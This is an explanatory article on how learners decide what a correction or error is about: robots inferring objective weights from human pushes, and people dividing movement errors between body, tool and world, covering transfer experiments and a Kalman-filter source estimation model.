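# Deciding which part of an objective a human correction is about

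## Why does a single correction leave open what should change?

In robotics and machine learning, learning from corrections means that a system changes its future behaviour after a person steps in and alters what it is doing. In a typical case, a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over an open laptop when a person pushes the arm to one side. The robot then has to work out what was wrong with its original path. The cup was probably too close to the laptop, but the push also changed other things about the path, and the robot cannot observe which of them the person had in mind. Neuroscientists study a related problem in people, who have to work out whether a movement went wrong because of their own body, the object in their hand or something else in the world.

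The robot's *objective* is what it tries to achieve. Engineers often write it as a sum over *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour that may matter to a person. Each feature has a *weight*, a number for how much it counts. Take three features of a whole path: closeness to the laptop ($f_1$), height above the table ($f_2$) and path length ($f_3$). The cost of a path is then

$$C = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3$$

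and the arm takes the path with the lowest cost. (Many papers use a reward to maximise instead, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.) A *correction* is an intervention by which a person tries to change what a learner is doing or has produced, so an edit to a chatbot's draft counts as well as a push.

Traditional robot controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, and that the push is therefore evidence about the right objective. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues make the fairly weak assumption that the path the person pushes towards is better, by the person's own standards,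 than the one the robot had planned. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, point out that the corrected path may be only an acceptable recovery from wherever the arm happened to be, not the path the person would have chosen from the start.

### Three explanations for one push

Suppose the push changes the three features by (−0.6, +0.1, +0.3). The cup ends up much farther from the laptop, slightly higher, and on a longer path. If the pushed path is the better one, it must have the lower cost:

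$$-0.6\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 + 0.3\,w_3 < 0$$

This is one inequality with three unknowns, and very different weights satisfy it. The table below shows three sets of weights applied to the original scene and to two scenes where someone has moved the laptop. The arm always chooses between the same straight path and detour, so the changes in height and length stay at +0.1 and +0.3, and only the change in closeness to the laptop differs. Each cell gives the cost of the detour minus the cost of the straight path, followed by the arm's choice.

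| Weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ | What matters to the person | Laptop under the straight path (−0.6) | Laptop off to one side (−0.2) | Laptop under the detour (+0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | Only distance from the laptop | −0.3, detour | −0.1, detour | +0.2, straight |
| (1, 0, 1) | The laptop and a short path | −0.3, detour | +0.1, straight | +0.7, straight |
| (0, −3, 0) | Only carrying the cup higher | −0.3, detour | −0.3, detour | −0.3, detour |

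In the original scene, the three objectives agree exactly. When the laptop is to one side, the robot that also minimises path length goes straight, and the other two take the detour. When the laptop is under the detour, the robot that learned "higher is better" carries the coffee over it, even though it learned this from a push that kept the coffee away from the laptop.

The tie on the original scene isn't just a quirk of looking at the sign. Losey and colleagues approximate the probability of a push with a formula in which the weights enter only through the difference in reward between the two paths. That difference is 0.3 in all three rows, so the push is equally probable under each of them, and only what the robot believed beforehand can favour one. (The update rules that robots actually use add further assumptions to pick among the candidates.)

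In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), each correction defines a hyperplane in the space of possible weights, and the learner discards all the weights on one side of it. With three features, the hyperplane is an ordinary plane. It passes through the origin, so a single correction rules out half of the directions in which the weights could point and leaves the other half open.

The example is simplified because it gives the arm only two paths. A real arm plans over every path it could take, so a robot with the weights (0, −3, 0) would probably lift the cup as high as it could reach, and the person would notice and push again. Some wrong explanations would therefore show up quickly, but the more worrying ones produce sensible behaviour until somebody rearranges the table.

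Real pushes change several features at once in this way. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and that a learner can fit the correction but attribute it to the wrong change. They also tested a scene with a harmless cup next to the laptop. None of the models trained on arm movements alone learned that the laptop was the thing to avoid. All of them heavily penalized the area where the laptop and the cup had stood.

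Early experiments mostly avoided the difficulty. Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people push a robot arm carrying a cup over a laptop. People used significantly less force and spent less time correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it returned to its plan. But the learning robot's objective had only two features, its velocity and the one feature the task was about, so the researchers had more or less told it what the push was about. They acknowledged this, and wrote that with larger sets of features the robot would have to work out what the person was trying to correct.

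More data of the same kind may not help either. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who gives several full demonstrations of carrying a cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. Either the distance doesn't matter to this person, or it does and they had no attention to spare for it. In Merker and colleagues' mathematical model, if the person paid no attention to a feature, every weight on that feature explains the demonstrations equally well.

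### What else the push could be about

So far every explanation has been a set of weights on three known features. But the fault may lie somewhere else entirely:

- *The weight of a known feature.* The robot measures closeness to the laptop and gives it too little weight.
- *A feature the robot lacks.* The arm was blocking the person's view of the screen, and nothing in $f_1$, $f_2$ or $f_3$ measures that.
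- *Its beliefs about the world.* The weights are fine, but the camera places the laptop ten centimetres to the left of where it really is.
- *Its execution.* The planned path clears the laptop, and a worn joint lets the arm sag away from the plan.
- *Nothing.* The person was reaching for a pen and knocked the arm, or pushed it clumsily.

A missing feature is a case of *misspecification*, which means that no setting of the weights on the learner's known features matches what the person wants. The robot may still interpret the push using only the features it has. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) removed features from a robot's set and then let it learn from people's corrections to those features. A robot that learned from every push made sizeable changes to the weights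 of the features it still had. This is *unintended learning*, a change to a part of the objective that the person did not mean to correct. Working out the missing feature from the push is even harder. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) noted in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that a single correction is very little data compared with all the features that could be missing. The person may have to teach the feature separately, for example with a *feature trace*, a demonstration that starts where the feature is strong (directly over the laptop, say) and moves to where it is weak.

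Wrong beliefs and poor execution cause many robot failures, though they are easy to overlook in work on objectives. In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 90 simulated manipulation puzzles, such as separating two interlocked parts, and stated each goal in words. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robots by writing code, solved 86% of them when it could read the exact state of the simulator and start over, and 43% when it had sensor readings and a single attempt. That comparison changes both the information and the number of attempts. In a narrower test on 15 puzzles where the model had done worse from sensors alone, giving it the positions and shapes of the parts raised its success rate from 24% to 60%. The goals stayed the same throughout, so a person who grabbed the gripper and moved it would have been supplying facts about geometry or making up for a badly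 executed motion. A learner that responded by changing the weights in its objective would make a correct objective worse.

Losey and colleagues give the example of a clumsy push, in which a person means to move the arm down towards the table but accidentally tilts the coffee too, so only part of the correction is intended. Sometimes the whole intervention is unnecessary. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm placing shapes into coloured holes. For some of them the arm was on course to succeed in 75% of trials, for others in 25%. People were more likely to correct the competent robot when it needed no correction, and they tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot did need. The researchers had predicted the reverse on both counts. Whether a person pushes is therefore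 weaker evidence of whether the robot is at fault than it looks, and how much weaker seems to depend on the robot's track record.

Spoken corrections are easier to sort than physical ones. The system in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) uses a language model to classify each remark as concerning either a constraint or preference, or a detail of a skill or object, and routes it accordingly. It is mostly clear from the wording that "The user prefers milk to coke" is a preference, but a shove to the elbow of a robot arm has no wording to indicate its category.

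### The stone that falls short

People face a version of this problem whenever they move. In *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, Berniker and Kording (2008) give the example of someone who throws a stone and sees it land short. The stone may be heavier than the thrower thought, or the arm may be weaker. Deciding which of several possible causes produced an error, and so what to update, is called *credit assignment*.

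Researchers usually describe what gets updated as an *internal model*, the brain's learned representation of how motor commands move the body or a held object. The model predicts how a movement will look and feel, and the difference between that prediction and what the person observes is a *sensory prediction error*. (*Sensory* may be too narrow a word, since *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning* presents evidence that the relevant error combines several senses rather than vision alone.) To study such errors, experimenters impose a *perturbation*, such as a force that pushes the hand sideways or a cursor that moves at an angle to the hidden hand. People gradually compensate. When the experimenter removes the perturbation, they keep compensating for a while and so err in the opposite direction. This leftover error is called the *aftereffect*, and it shows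 what they learned.

A sensory prediction error is not an instruction from another person. Nobody sends it, and it carries no information about what anybody wants. Oza, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Limb-related sensory prediction errors and task-related performance errors facilitate human sensorimotor learning*, showed that it can change people's movements even when they are succeeding. Their participants reached for a target that jumped 10 degrees to one side, while the cursor stayed locked on the direction of the old target. For one group the researchers enlarged the target so that the cursor always hit it. This group had no failure to fix, and still showed an aftereffect of about 4 degrees. (The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 7.8 degrees.)

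The thrower's goal also never comes into question, since the thrower wants the stone to go the same distance before and after the throw. A heavy stone corresponds to the robot's wrong belief about the world, and a weak arm corresponds roughly to its trouble with execution. Nothing in the example corresponds to a wrong weight in the objective, which is what a push on a robot arm is most often supposed to reveal.

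In both cases, though, different explanations can correct today's error equally well. Whether the thrower blames the stone or the arm, the remedy for the next throw with the same arm and stone is to throw harder. The explanations call for different adjustments only when something changes. If the stone is heavy, the thrower should also throw it harder with the left arm, and should move the right arm normally when it is empty. If the right arm is weak, it needs more effort with or without the stone, and the left arm needs no adjustment. The share of learning that carries over when one thing changes, such as the hand or the object, is called *transfer*, and experimenters use it to measure an attribution they cannot see directly. In *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task*, Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had people learn the weight of a cup of water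 and then switch hands, cups or both.

An experiment from October 2026 resembles the laptop table example, with people in place of the robot. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) slowly rotated a cursor up to 70 degrees away from the direction of people's hidden hands. They told one group about the rotation in advance and told another only that people's movements tend to become biased over time, which invited them to blame themselves. Both groups compensated well and hit the target about equally often during training, but they differed when the researchers took the cursor away and asked everyone to reach straight for the target. Compared with people who had heard neither explanation, the group that expected a bias of its own showed an aftereffect about 9 degrees larger, and the group that knew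 about the rotation showed one about 6 degrees smaller.

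## How do people divide a movement error between body, tool and world?

Researchers mainly use transfer tests to find out what people have blamed for an error. In these tests, researchers change the hand or the object after training, as with the thrower's arm and stone. Asking people helps only a little, because much of this learning happens without their noticing.

People correct a movement while they are making it, so whether they succeed after the switch reveals fairly little about what they expected when the movement began. Researchers have to infer that expectation from physical measures, such as how high a cup rises or how hard a hand pushes against an invisible wall.

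### Cups of water

Kong and colleagues measured transfer between hands and between objects in a single task. Their 30 participants, all right-handed students, carried a slim cup towards a small light 15.5 cm in front of them. A full cup weighed 220 g, including 120 g of water. The cup stood on a narrow platform and lost its support as soon as it moved, so the hand had to carry the whole weight from the start. People who expect a full cup and get an empty one push up too hard, and the cup rises above the straight path. The height of the rise shows how much weight they expected. The researchers analysed only the movement before peak speed, when participants had little time to correct it.

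Before some trials, a syringe drew the water out of the transparent cup through a thin tube. Participants watched, so they knew when the cup was empty. After a few trials with a full cup, they still lifted the empty one too high.

Arms differ in how far they overshoot for a given misjudgement, so the researchers calibrated each person. In some blocks of trials the hand carried an empty cup several times in a row, which gave a nearly flat path and a baseline height. In others it carried a full cup three to five times and then the same cup with the water gone. The extra height on that last trial, divided by the missing 120 g, is the arm's *compliance*. The height on a transfer trial then converts into grams:

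$$\text{weight still expected} = \frac{H_{\text{transfer}} - H_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{compliance}}$$

Dividing the result by 120 g gives the share of the learning that transferred.

Eleven of the participants changed hand and cup together. They carried the full cup with the right hand, then an emptied but otherwise identical cup with the left. The emptied cup rose 1.2 mm on average, 0.8 mm more than the baseline of 0.4 mm. Given the left arm's compliance of 39.3 mm per kilogram, that difference corresponds to about 20 g, so the left hand moved as though a sixth of the water were still there. (The mean of the participants' individual percentages is 16.3%.) The other 19 participants changed only the hand in one session and only the cup in another, a day apart.

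| What changed after training | Learning that survived |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% (by definition) |
| Only the cup | 73.7% |
| Only the hand | 40.6% |
| Both hand and cup | 16.3% |

Kong and colleagues think the 16% that survived both changes is probably skill at the task itself, and they subtract it from the other two figures. That leaves about 24% of the learning tied to the cup and 57% tied to the hand. (Their abstract gives 25% and 58%.)

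The three components add up to 98%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 100%. Changing the cup led to a loss of about 26 percentage points when the hand stayed the same, and about 24 when the hand changed too. So the loss from a new cup hardly depends on which hand carries it, as one would expect if the nervous system keeps separate estimates for the hand and the cup and adds them together. If people had learned only about one particular pairing of hand and cup, changing either would have removed nearly all of what they learned.

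The exact percentages are less certain than the finding that the hand's share exceeds the cup's. Kong and colleagues took the 16% from one group of people and subtracted it from the results of another. Their confidence interval for the cup's share (15% to 34%) seems to treat the 16% as exact, so the true uncertainty must be somewhat larger. The comparison between hand and cup is safer because it was made within the same 19 people and the subtraction cancels out.

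The result is odd because the participants were learning the weight of the water, which is a fact about the cup. They could see the water, and they knew the two cups were identical. Someone who attributed the weight entirely to the cup would have carried the whole adjustment over to the left hand. Kong and colleagues describe the large share of the adjustment tied to the hand as a misattribution to the body.

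Part of the 57% could instead be a carry-over from recent movement. Kong and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people who have just squeezed an unrelated object hard go on to grip a familiar object too hard, even though the squeeze wasn't an error and there was nothing to attribute. Any such carry-over in the 57% would show where the learning is stored, but reveal little about what the brain took the cause to be. The transfer test can't separate carry-over from attribution, which limits every experiment that uses it.

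Learning tied to the hand can make performance worse when the object changes. After people learn to lift a lopsided object, they lift it badly once they turn it round. According to Kong and colleagues, the hand keeps compensating for weight on the side that used to be heavy, even though the weight is now on the other side.

### Letting go of the robot

An older version of the test removes the object. In *Reach adaptation*, Kluzik, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2008) had people reach while holding the handle of a robot that pushed on their hands, then tested whether the aftereffect persisted without the robot. In one test people kept holding the robot's handle with the force switched off, and in the other they reached freely with the handle detached from the robot.

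Kong and colleagues point out that the two tests are mechanically equivalent, since nothing pushes on the hand in either. The aftereffect persisted in free reaching, so people had apparently learned something about their own arms. But it was significantly smaller there than on the robot. Recalibrating the arm alone should have made it equally large in both tests, so people had apparently learned something about the robot too.

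Kong and colleagues note that in force experiments like this, the aftereffects are small once people let go of the robot. This suggests that most of the learning was tied to the robot, whereas in the cup experiment most of it was tied to the hand. Kong and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the difference. Few people have ever held a robot arm that pushes them sideways, so they would readily attribute errors to it, but they have little uncertainty about a cup because it is an everyday object. That is plausible, but the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways, and neither varied familiarity on its own.

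These experiments also don't really separate the tool from the rest of the world, because detaching the handle removes both the tool and the source of the disturbance. Someone who has learned that this handle is strange would behave much the same afterwards as someone who has learned that the whole apparatus pushes people about. Kong and colleagues suggest treating the object as a property of the environment. To tell tool and world apart, an experimenter would have to give people the same tool in different surroundings, or a different tool in the same surroundings. Most of the evidence therefore distinguishes only between the body and everything outside it.

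### Do people blame themselves for slow changes?

Bodies mostly change slowly, as when muscles tire over an afternoon, while changes in the world, such as a gust of wind or a heavier box, are often sudden. A brain that had learned this regularity would attribute gradual errors to the body and sudden ones to the world. In the transfer test, learning from a gradually introduced perturbation should therefore carry over more to a new tool, and less to the other arm, than learning from a sudden one.

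*Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* (Berniker and Kording, 2011) is mainly about a model of how the brain might judge where an error came from, but it also describes two studies comparing gradual and sudden forces. Kluzik and colleagues found larger aftereffects in free reaching when the robot's force had built up gradually than when it had started abruptly. Malfait and Ostry (2004) had people learn a force with one arm and then meet it at full strength with the other. The second arm's initial errors were roughly twice as large after gradual training as after sudden training.

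Fercho and Baugh (2014), in *It's too quick to blame myself*, tested the idea with lifting. Thirty-nine people lifted a small black cube 90 times. For 20 of them, its weight rose from 400 g to 570 g in steps of about 4%, and none of them reported noticing. For the other 19, it stayed at 400 g for 45 lifts and then jumped to 570 g. The experimenters swapped identical-looking cubes while special glasses blocked the participants' view. By the end of training, both groups were lifting the cube with the same force. Then everyone lifted a larger red cube they had never handled.

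When people lift something, the force builds up fastest when it reaches about half the weight they expect, so the force at that moment indicates the expected weight before the object leaves the table. Over the first three lifts of the red cube, this force was about 1 newton higher in the gradual group than in the sudden group. The black cube had gained 170 g, which weighs about 1.67 newtons, so expecting the same increase in the red cube would raise this force by about half that, or 0.83 newtons. The gradual group therefore seems to have expected roughly the whole increase in the new object too, while the sudden group expected it only in the old one. By the last three of the ten lifts, the difference had disappeared.

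Fercho and Baugh think that people attribute the slow change to themselves. The differences in force are only modestly significant (p = 0.032 and 0.044), and the researchers discuss other explanations. One is that participants decided the cubes were made of denser material than they looked, but they would then have expected the red cube to weigh about 2,000 g and lifted it much harder than they did.

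The same objection seems to apply to a weak arm, though. An arm that has lost 30% of its strength needs proportionally more effort for everything, so the extra should have been larger for a big, heavy cube than for a small one. Instead it was roughly constant at 170 g, which looks more like the effect of a heavier forearm than a weaker one, if it concerns the body at all.

In *Different strategy of hand choice after learning*, a force resisted only the dominant hand, and on some trials people could choose which hand to reach with. They avoided the dominant hand more when the resistance had built up gradually than when it had started abruptly. This fits the idea that they had come to see the arm itself as weak, but it isn't strong evidence, since avoiding a hand that meets resistance makes sense whatever the cause.

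### Experiments that found no effect of speed

Other researchers have looked for the difference between gradual and abrupt changes and did not find it. Carroll, de Rugy and colleagues (2015), in *Enhanced crosslimb transfer of force-field learning*, criticized earlier studies for measuring transfer between arms by how far a robot's force pushed the untrained arm off a straight path. A person can reduce that deviation by stiffening the arm or correcting faster, without knowing which way the force will push.

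Carroll and colleagues used a *force channel* instead. On some trials the robot held the hand to a straight path between two simulated walls and recorded how hard the person pressed against them. Someone who expects a push to the right will press left even when no push comes, so the force on the wall measures their prediction.

Carroll and colleagues had 48 participants, in six groups of eight, train for 420 reaches. On most of these, the robot pushed the hand at right angles to its movement with a force proportional to its speed, about 9 newtons at the required speed. In the gradual groups, the force grew from zero to full strength over the first half of training. Everyone then made eight reaches in the channel with the untrained arm. About 26% of the learning transferred to that arm when people had trained in a vertical plane running straight ahead of the body, compared with 9% when they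 had trained in the horizontal plane. Transfer did not depend on whether the force was introduced gradually or abruptly in either plane. An earlier channel experiment, which Carroll and colleagues summarise, had found about 12% transfer with either schedule.

This measure is better than path error, and the result counts against the claim that slow changes transfer less between arms. But eight people per group is a small sample for showing no difference. Carroll and colleagues also compared the two schedules only in people who trained the right arm and switched to the left.

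Transfer between arms was 26% in one plane and 9% in the other, even though the same robot caused the errors in both. The left and right arms are mirror images, so a sideways push at the handle loads their joints in conflicting ways, while a push within the upright plane loads them identically. How much learning transfers evidently depends on whether the other arm can use it, as well as on what the learner thinks went wrong. This makes transfer a poor measure of what the learner blames, both in the studies that found an effect of speed and in those that didn't.

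In *State-Based Delay Representation and Its Transfer from a Game of Pong*, Avraham, Leib and colleagues (2017) expected a gradual change to transfer better and didn't find this either. People played a video game in which they hit a ball with a paddle that lagged behind the hand by up to a tenth of a second. They then made movements without seeing where their hands were. In two experiments with 20 people each, one on reaching and one on following a moving target, it made no difference whether the lag had grown gradually or appeared at once.

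This is limited evidence about what people blamed for the error, because they used the same hand and device throughout. Their learning could carry over to the new task whether they attributed the error to the arm or to the device.

People compensated for the lag by moving farther, although the correct adjustment was to move earlier. After the delayed game, the hand travelled an extra 1.1 to 1.6 mm for every centimetre the target travelled, and it didn't start any sooner relative to the target. People had treated the late paddle as one that moved too little. This mistake works within the game, because a late paddle is short of where it should be at any given moment, but it made people overshoot once the paddle was gone.

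These studies make it likely that slow changes shift some learning towards the body, but how much is uncertain. The best support comes from experiments that changed the tool (Kluzik and colleagues' free reaches and Fercho and Baugh's red cube). The null results come from experiments that switched the arm or the task, where the prediction is harder to test.

A gradual change also produces smaller errors than an abrupt one, and people often don't notice it. Fercho and Baugh acknowledged that either the small errors or the lack of awareness could have produced their result. Two other experiments come closer to separating these explanations, one by varying the size of the error and the other by varying what people believed about its cause.

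### How much of an error people take on themselves

Wilke, Synofzik and Lindner (2013), in *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes*, tried to measure how people attributed the error in each movement. Eleven people pointed in directions they chose while a white disc stood in for their fingertip, which they couldn't see. The disc randomly either moved with the finger or veered 5, 10, 20 or 40 degrees to one side. The participants knew this would happen. After each movement, they marked the direction they thought they had pointed.

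Suppose someone pointed at 60 degrees and the disc went to 80. They could report 60, attributing the whole discrepancy to the apparatus, or 80, attributing it all to their own movement. Most reports fell in between. The next trial, which had no disc, tested whether the person's sense of their own pointing had shifted. The shares in this table are Wilke and colleagues' averages, and the figures in degrees are each share multiplied by the rotation.

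| Rotation of the disc | Share people took as their own | In degrees | Shift on the next trial, as a share of the rotation | In degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 54% | 2.7° | Not distinguishable from zero | – |
| 10° | 57% | 5.7° | 20% | 2.0° |
| 20° | 38% | 7.6° | 14% | 2.8° |
| 40° | 19% | 7.6° | 7% | 2.8° |

People attributed to themselves about half of a small discrepancy and a fifth of a large one. The amount they attributed to themselves levelled off at around 7.6 degrees and did not increase when the rotation doubled from 20 to 40 degrees. The shift on the next trial also levelled off, at a bit more than a third of that amount. Strictly speaking, they were wrong to attribute any of the discrepancy to themselves, since the experimenters had caused every rotation and had told them to expect the rotations.

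Wilke and colleagues found that, among trials with the same rotation, people shifted more after those on which they had accepted more of the discrepancy. Blame therefore seems to affect learning, rather than people just learning less from big errors. The link held for rotations of 10, 20 and 40 degrees, though the evidence was much weaker at 40. It was absent after undistorted trials, so a general drift in people's reports probably doesn't explain it.

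It is still unclear whether the reports measure blame. Wilke and colleagues asked people where the finger had gone and never asked about causes, and vision tends to pull a person's sense of where their hand is. If the pull was strong on one trial, some of it might have lingered into the next. The results would then look the same even if the brain hadn't judged any cause.

### Changing the explanation and nothing else

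The instruction experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because it manipulated the suspected cause instead of inferring it. It built on their earlier experiment, which used the same gradual rotation without any hint about causes. The cursor's rotation changed by half a degree per trial, rising to 70 degrees and then falling to 25. The aftereffect was 10.0 degrees when the rotation first reached 25 degrees, 13.0 degrees when it reached 70, and 13.6 degrees when it returned to 25.

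So the aftereffect barely changed with the size of the rotation. Wang and colleagues explain this by proposing that people attribute up to perhaps 10 to 15 degrees of error to their own bias and the rest to the experimenter, and that when told to stop compensating, they stop only for the part they consider external. Wilke and colleagues' participants also seemed to have a limit on how much error they would attribute to themselves. That limit was lower, but it was estimated from single random errors rather than after long practice.

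Before this training, the same people had completed two blocks in which the cursor abruptly rotated by 70 degrees, and they showed almost no aftereffect. This fits the idea that people blame sudden changes on the world, but the blocks lasted only 20 trials each and the researchers had explained the rotation beforehand, which could also explain the result.

The follow-up added a different story for each group. The group that knew about the rotation heard its whole schedule, including the half-degree steps. The other group heard that the cursor might or might not follow their movements, and that people's sense of where their hand is can drift when they can't see it.

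These stories raised the aftereffect by 9.2 degrees in the group that expected an internal cause and lowered it by 6.4 degrees in the group that knew about the rotation. The second figure is closer to the effect of an explanation alone, because that group went through the blocks with the abrupt rotation, as people had in the original experiment. The group that expected an internal cause skipped those blocks, which would have drawn attention to the experimenter's role, so its larger aftereffect reflects a difference in experience as well as in instructions.

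The result is hard for accounts that leave out causes to explain. If the aftereffect were a habit formed by repeating the same reach, or a product of being rewarded with hits, it should have been equally large in both groups, because they made similar movements and hit the target about equally often. Wang and colleagues also consider whether people were unable to switch off a deliberate strategy, and reply that people switched one off within a single trial after the abrupt rotation. But that case was easier, because those people knew exactly what they were compensating for. Someone whose correction built up half a degree at a time may not know how much of it was deliberate.

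### Learning that ignores the explanation

Wang and colleagues showed the cursor 1.5 seconds late in these experiments to suppress another kind of learning, which they call *implicit recalibration*. It adjusts movements automatically in response to sensory prediction errors, and seems to do so regardless of where an error came from.

The evidence comes from a task in which a cursor travels at a fixed angle to the target, whatever the hand does. The researchers told people that they had no control over the cursor and should ignore it and reach straight for the target. People therefore had no reason to doubt the cause of the error and nothing to gain from compensating for it. Their reaches still drifted in the opposite direction when the cursor appeared without delay at 30 degrees from the target, but not when it appeared 1.5 seconds late.

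People therefore seem to have at least two ways of learning from a movement error. One takes account of the likely cause, and a sentence of instruction can change it, while the other adjusts the movement whatever the cause. This makes the title of Wilke and colleagues' paper look too strong. The paper concludes that recalibration depends on attribution, but its participants saw the disc in real time, when automatic recalibration should have been at work. Gastrock and colleagues (2020) found an intermediate result, in which implicit aftereffects shrank but persisted when the error was visibly external.

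We don't know how the two kinds of learning combine in an ordinary movement. Wang and colleagues measured each under conditions designed to exclude the other, but a person reaching for a real cup uses both at once.

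## What calculation would assign an error to its most likely source?

In 2008, Berniker and Kording proposed a calculation that would divide an error between the body and the world, as people seemed to do with the cups of water. They built it into a simulated arm that keeps separate estimates for the body and the world and tracks how uncertain each one is. When either could explain an error, the more uncertain estimate changes more. For example, a thrower who has just weighed the stone should attribute a short throw mostly to their arm.

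### Dividing one error between two causes

Suppose a hand misses its target by 6 cm to the right. A fault in the arm contributed some amount $b$, a force from outside contributed $w$, and the rest is random noise:

$$e = b + w + \text{noise}$$

Before the reach, the learner's best guess for both $b$ and $w$ is zero, but it is less sure about the arm. It gives $b$ a variance of 4 and $w$ a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 as well. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so an arm fault of 2 cm or an outside effect of 1 cm would be nothing unusual.)

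A *Kalman filter* is a standard method for estimating quantities that nobody can measure directly. It predicts the next measurement, takes the difference between the prediction and the result, and adds a fraction of that difference to each estimate. The fraction is the estimate's *gain*. In this example, it equals the estimate's own variance divided by the total variance:

$$K_b = \frac{4}{4+1+1} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad K_w = \frac{1}{4+1+1} = \frac{1}{6}$$

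The filter predicted no error and the error was 6, so the body estimate moves by 4 and the world estimate by 1. The remaining 1 cm counts as noise. Swapping the two variances swaps the two answers:

| Variance of body, world | Body estimate | World estimate | Correction with the same arm | Correction that carries over to the other arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

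Both learners correct the next reach equally well, and they differ only when they switch arms. If $b$ and $w$ vary as much as the learner assumes, and follow bell curves, no other way of dividing the error is more accurate on average. But the division depends almost entirely on the assumed variances. If the same 6 cm disturbance keeps recurring, the first learner's estimates approach 4.8 and 1.2, which is still a ratio of four to one. That happens even if the whole disturbance came from outside, because practice shows the learner only how much to correct, not where the error came from.

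A different kind of observation can change the ratio. Suppose that after the first error the learner switches to its other arm, which it knows perfectly, and finds an outside effect of 4 cm where it expected 1 cm. The filter raises its estimate of the outside effect from 1 cm to about 2.4 cm. It also lowers its estimate for the first arm from 4 cm to about 2.9 cm, although that arm hasn't moved. This happens because the filter keeps track of roughly what the two causes added up to in the first error, so evidence that one is larger is also evidence that the other is smaller.

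### Thirteen parameters and one ratio

The full model applies the same rule to 13 parameters, which describe the inertia and damping of a two-jointed arm, a force field acting on the hand and a mass strapped to the forearm. The parameters' effects on the arm's movement don't simply add up, so Berniker and Kording used an *extended* Kalman filter. It changes each parameter slightly in simulation, measures how far the predicted movement shifts, and treats those shifts as additive. A parameter that could not have produced the observed error gets little or no share of it, however uncertain its value is.

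The uncertainties follow from an assumption about how much things change. Every parameter drifts at random, and the typical size of the drift is a fixed proportion of the parameter's normal value. One proportion applies to everything in the body and another to everything in the world. Their absolute size affects how fast the model learns, which the researchers weren't studying, so they adjusted only the ratio:

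$$\alpha = \frac{C_{\text{world}}}{C_{\text{body}}} = 0.4$$

This is a ratio of standard deviations, so the variances are in the ratio 0.16 to 1. With two sources of equal normal size, the body would get about 86% of the credit. (The example above, with variances of 4 and 1, has a ratio of 0.5.)

The model's first test was an experiment by Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994). People learned to reach against a robot's push on the right side of the workspace and then reached on the left. They did well on the left if the push depended on how fast their joints were turning, so that its direction turned with the arm, but poorly if it depended on the hand's velocity in space. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi concluded that the brain stores such forces in terms of joints. The source estimation model reproduces this pattern because it attributes most of the error to the body, and a mistaken estimate of one's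 own joints produces corrections that turn with the arm. It also reproduces a slight curve in people's paths in the joint-based test, which a purely joint-based account leaves out. The paths curved in the direction expected if people had attributed a little of the push to the world.

When the simulation switches to the other arm, only the estimate of the world carries over. That estimate is small, so transfer should be weak, and it should worsen performance if the force has reversed. Criscimagna-Hemminger and colleagues (2003) had found this pattern. People who trained one arm against a counterclockwise force could partly resist the same force with the other arm, while people who had trained against a clockwise force resisted the counterclockwise force less well than beginners.

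Learning also tends to transfer from the dominant hand to the other hand, but not the reverse. Berniker and Kording reproduce this by lowering the ratio to 0.1 for the non-dominant arm, arguing that people know that arm less well. The model then uses an error made with that arm almost entirely to update its estimate of that arm, which doesn't help the dominant arm. The explanation is reasonable, but it requires two values for the model's one free parameter.

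### How well the model fits

For three experiments, Berniker and Kording compared the model with versions that attributed all errors to the body or all errors to the world. In the second experiment, people reached with one arm inside a rotating room, which pushes a moving hand sideways, then reached with the other arm after the room stopped. In the third, people learned to move with a mass on one arm before the researchers moved it to the other. The table gives the typical gap between the simulated and measured sideways deviations, in millimetres.

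| Experiment | Body and world | Body only | World only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force field, new part of the workspace | 4.81 | 7.70 | 11.0 |
| Rotating room, other arm | 3.81 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Added mass, other arm | 16.46 | 23.46 | 17.28 |

The author manuscript gives two of the force-field figures, 4.81 and 11.0, in centimetres and the third in millimetres, almost certainly by mistake. If those units were correct, the body-only version would be six times better than the model the paper argues for, and the 11 cm gap would be about as long as a whole reach in a typical experiment of this kind. The table therefore gives all three in millimetres.

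The combined model outperforms the body-only and world-only versions in every experiment, though with the added mass it outperforms the world-only version by only 5%. Those two versions are the same model with the ratio set to nearly zero or to a very large number. Berniker and Kording chose 0.4 because it fitted these experiments about as well as any value could, so the combined model was bound to do at least roughly as well overall as either extreme. Its better performance in every experiment with a single ratio is more informative, because choosing the ratio this way did not guarantee it.

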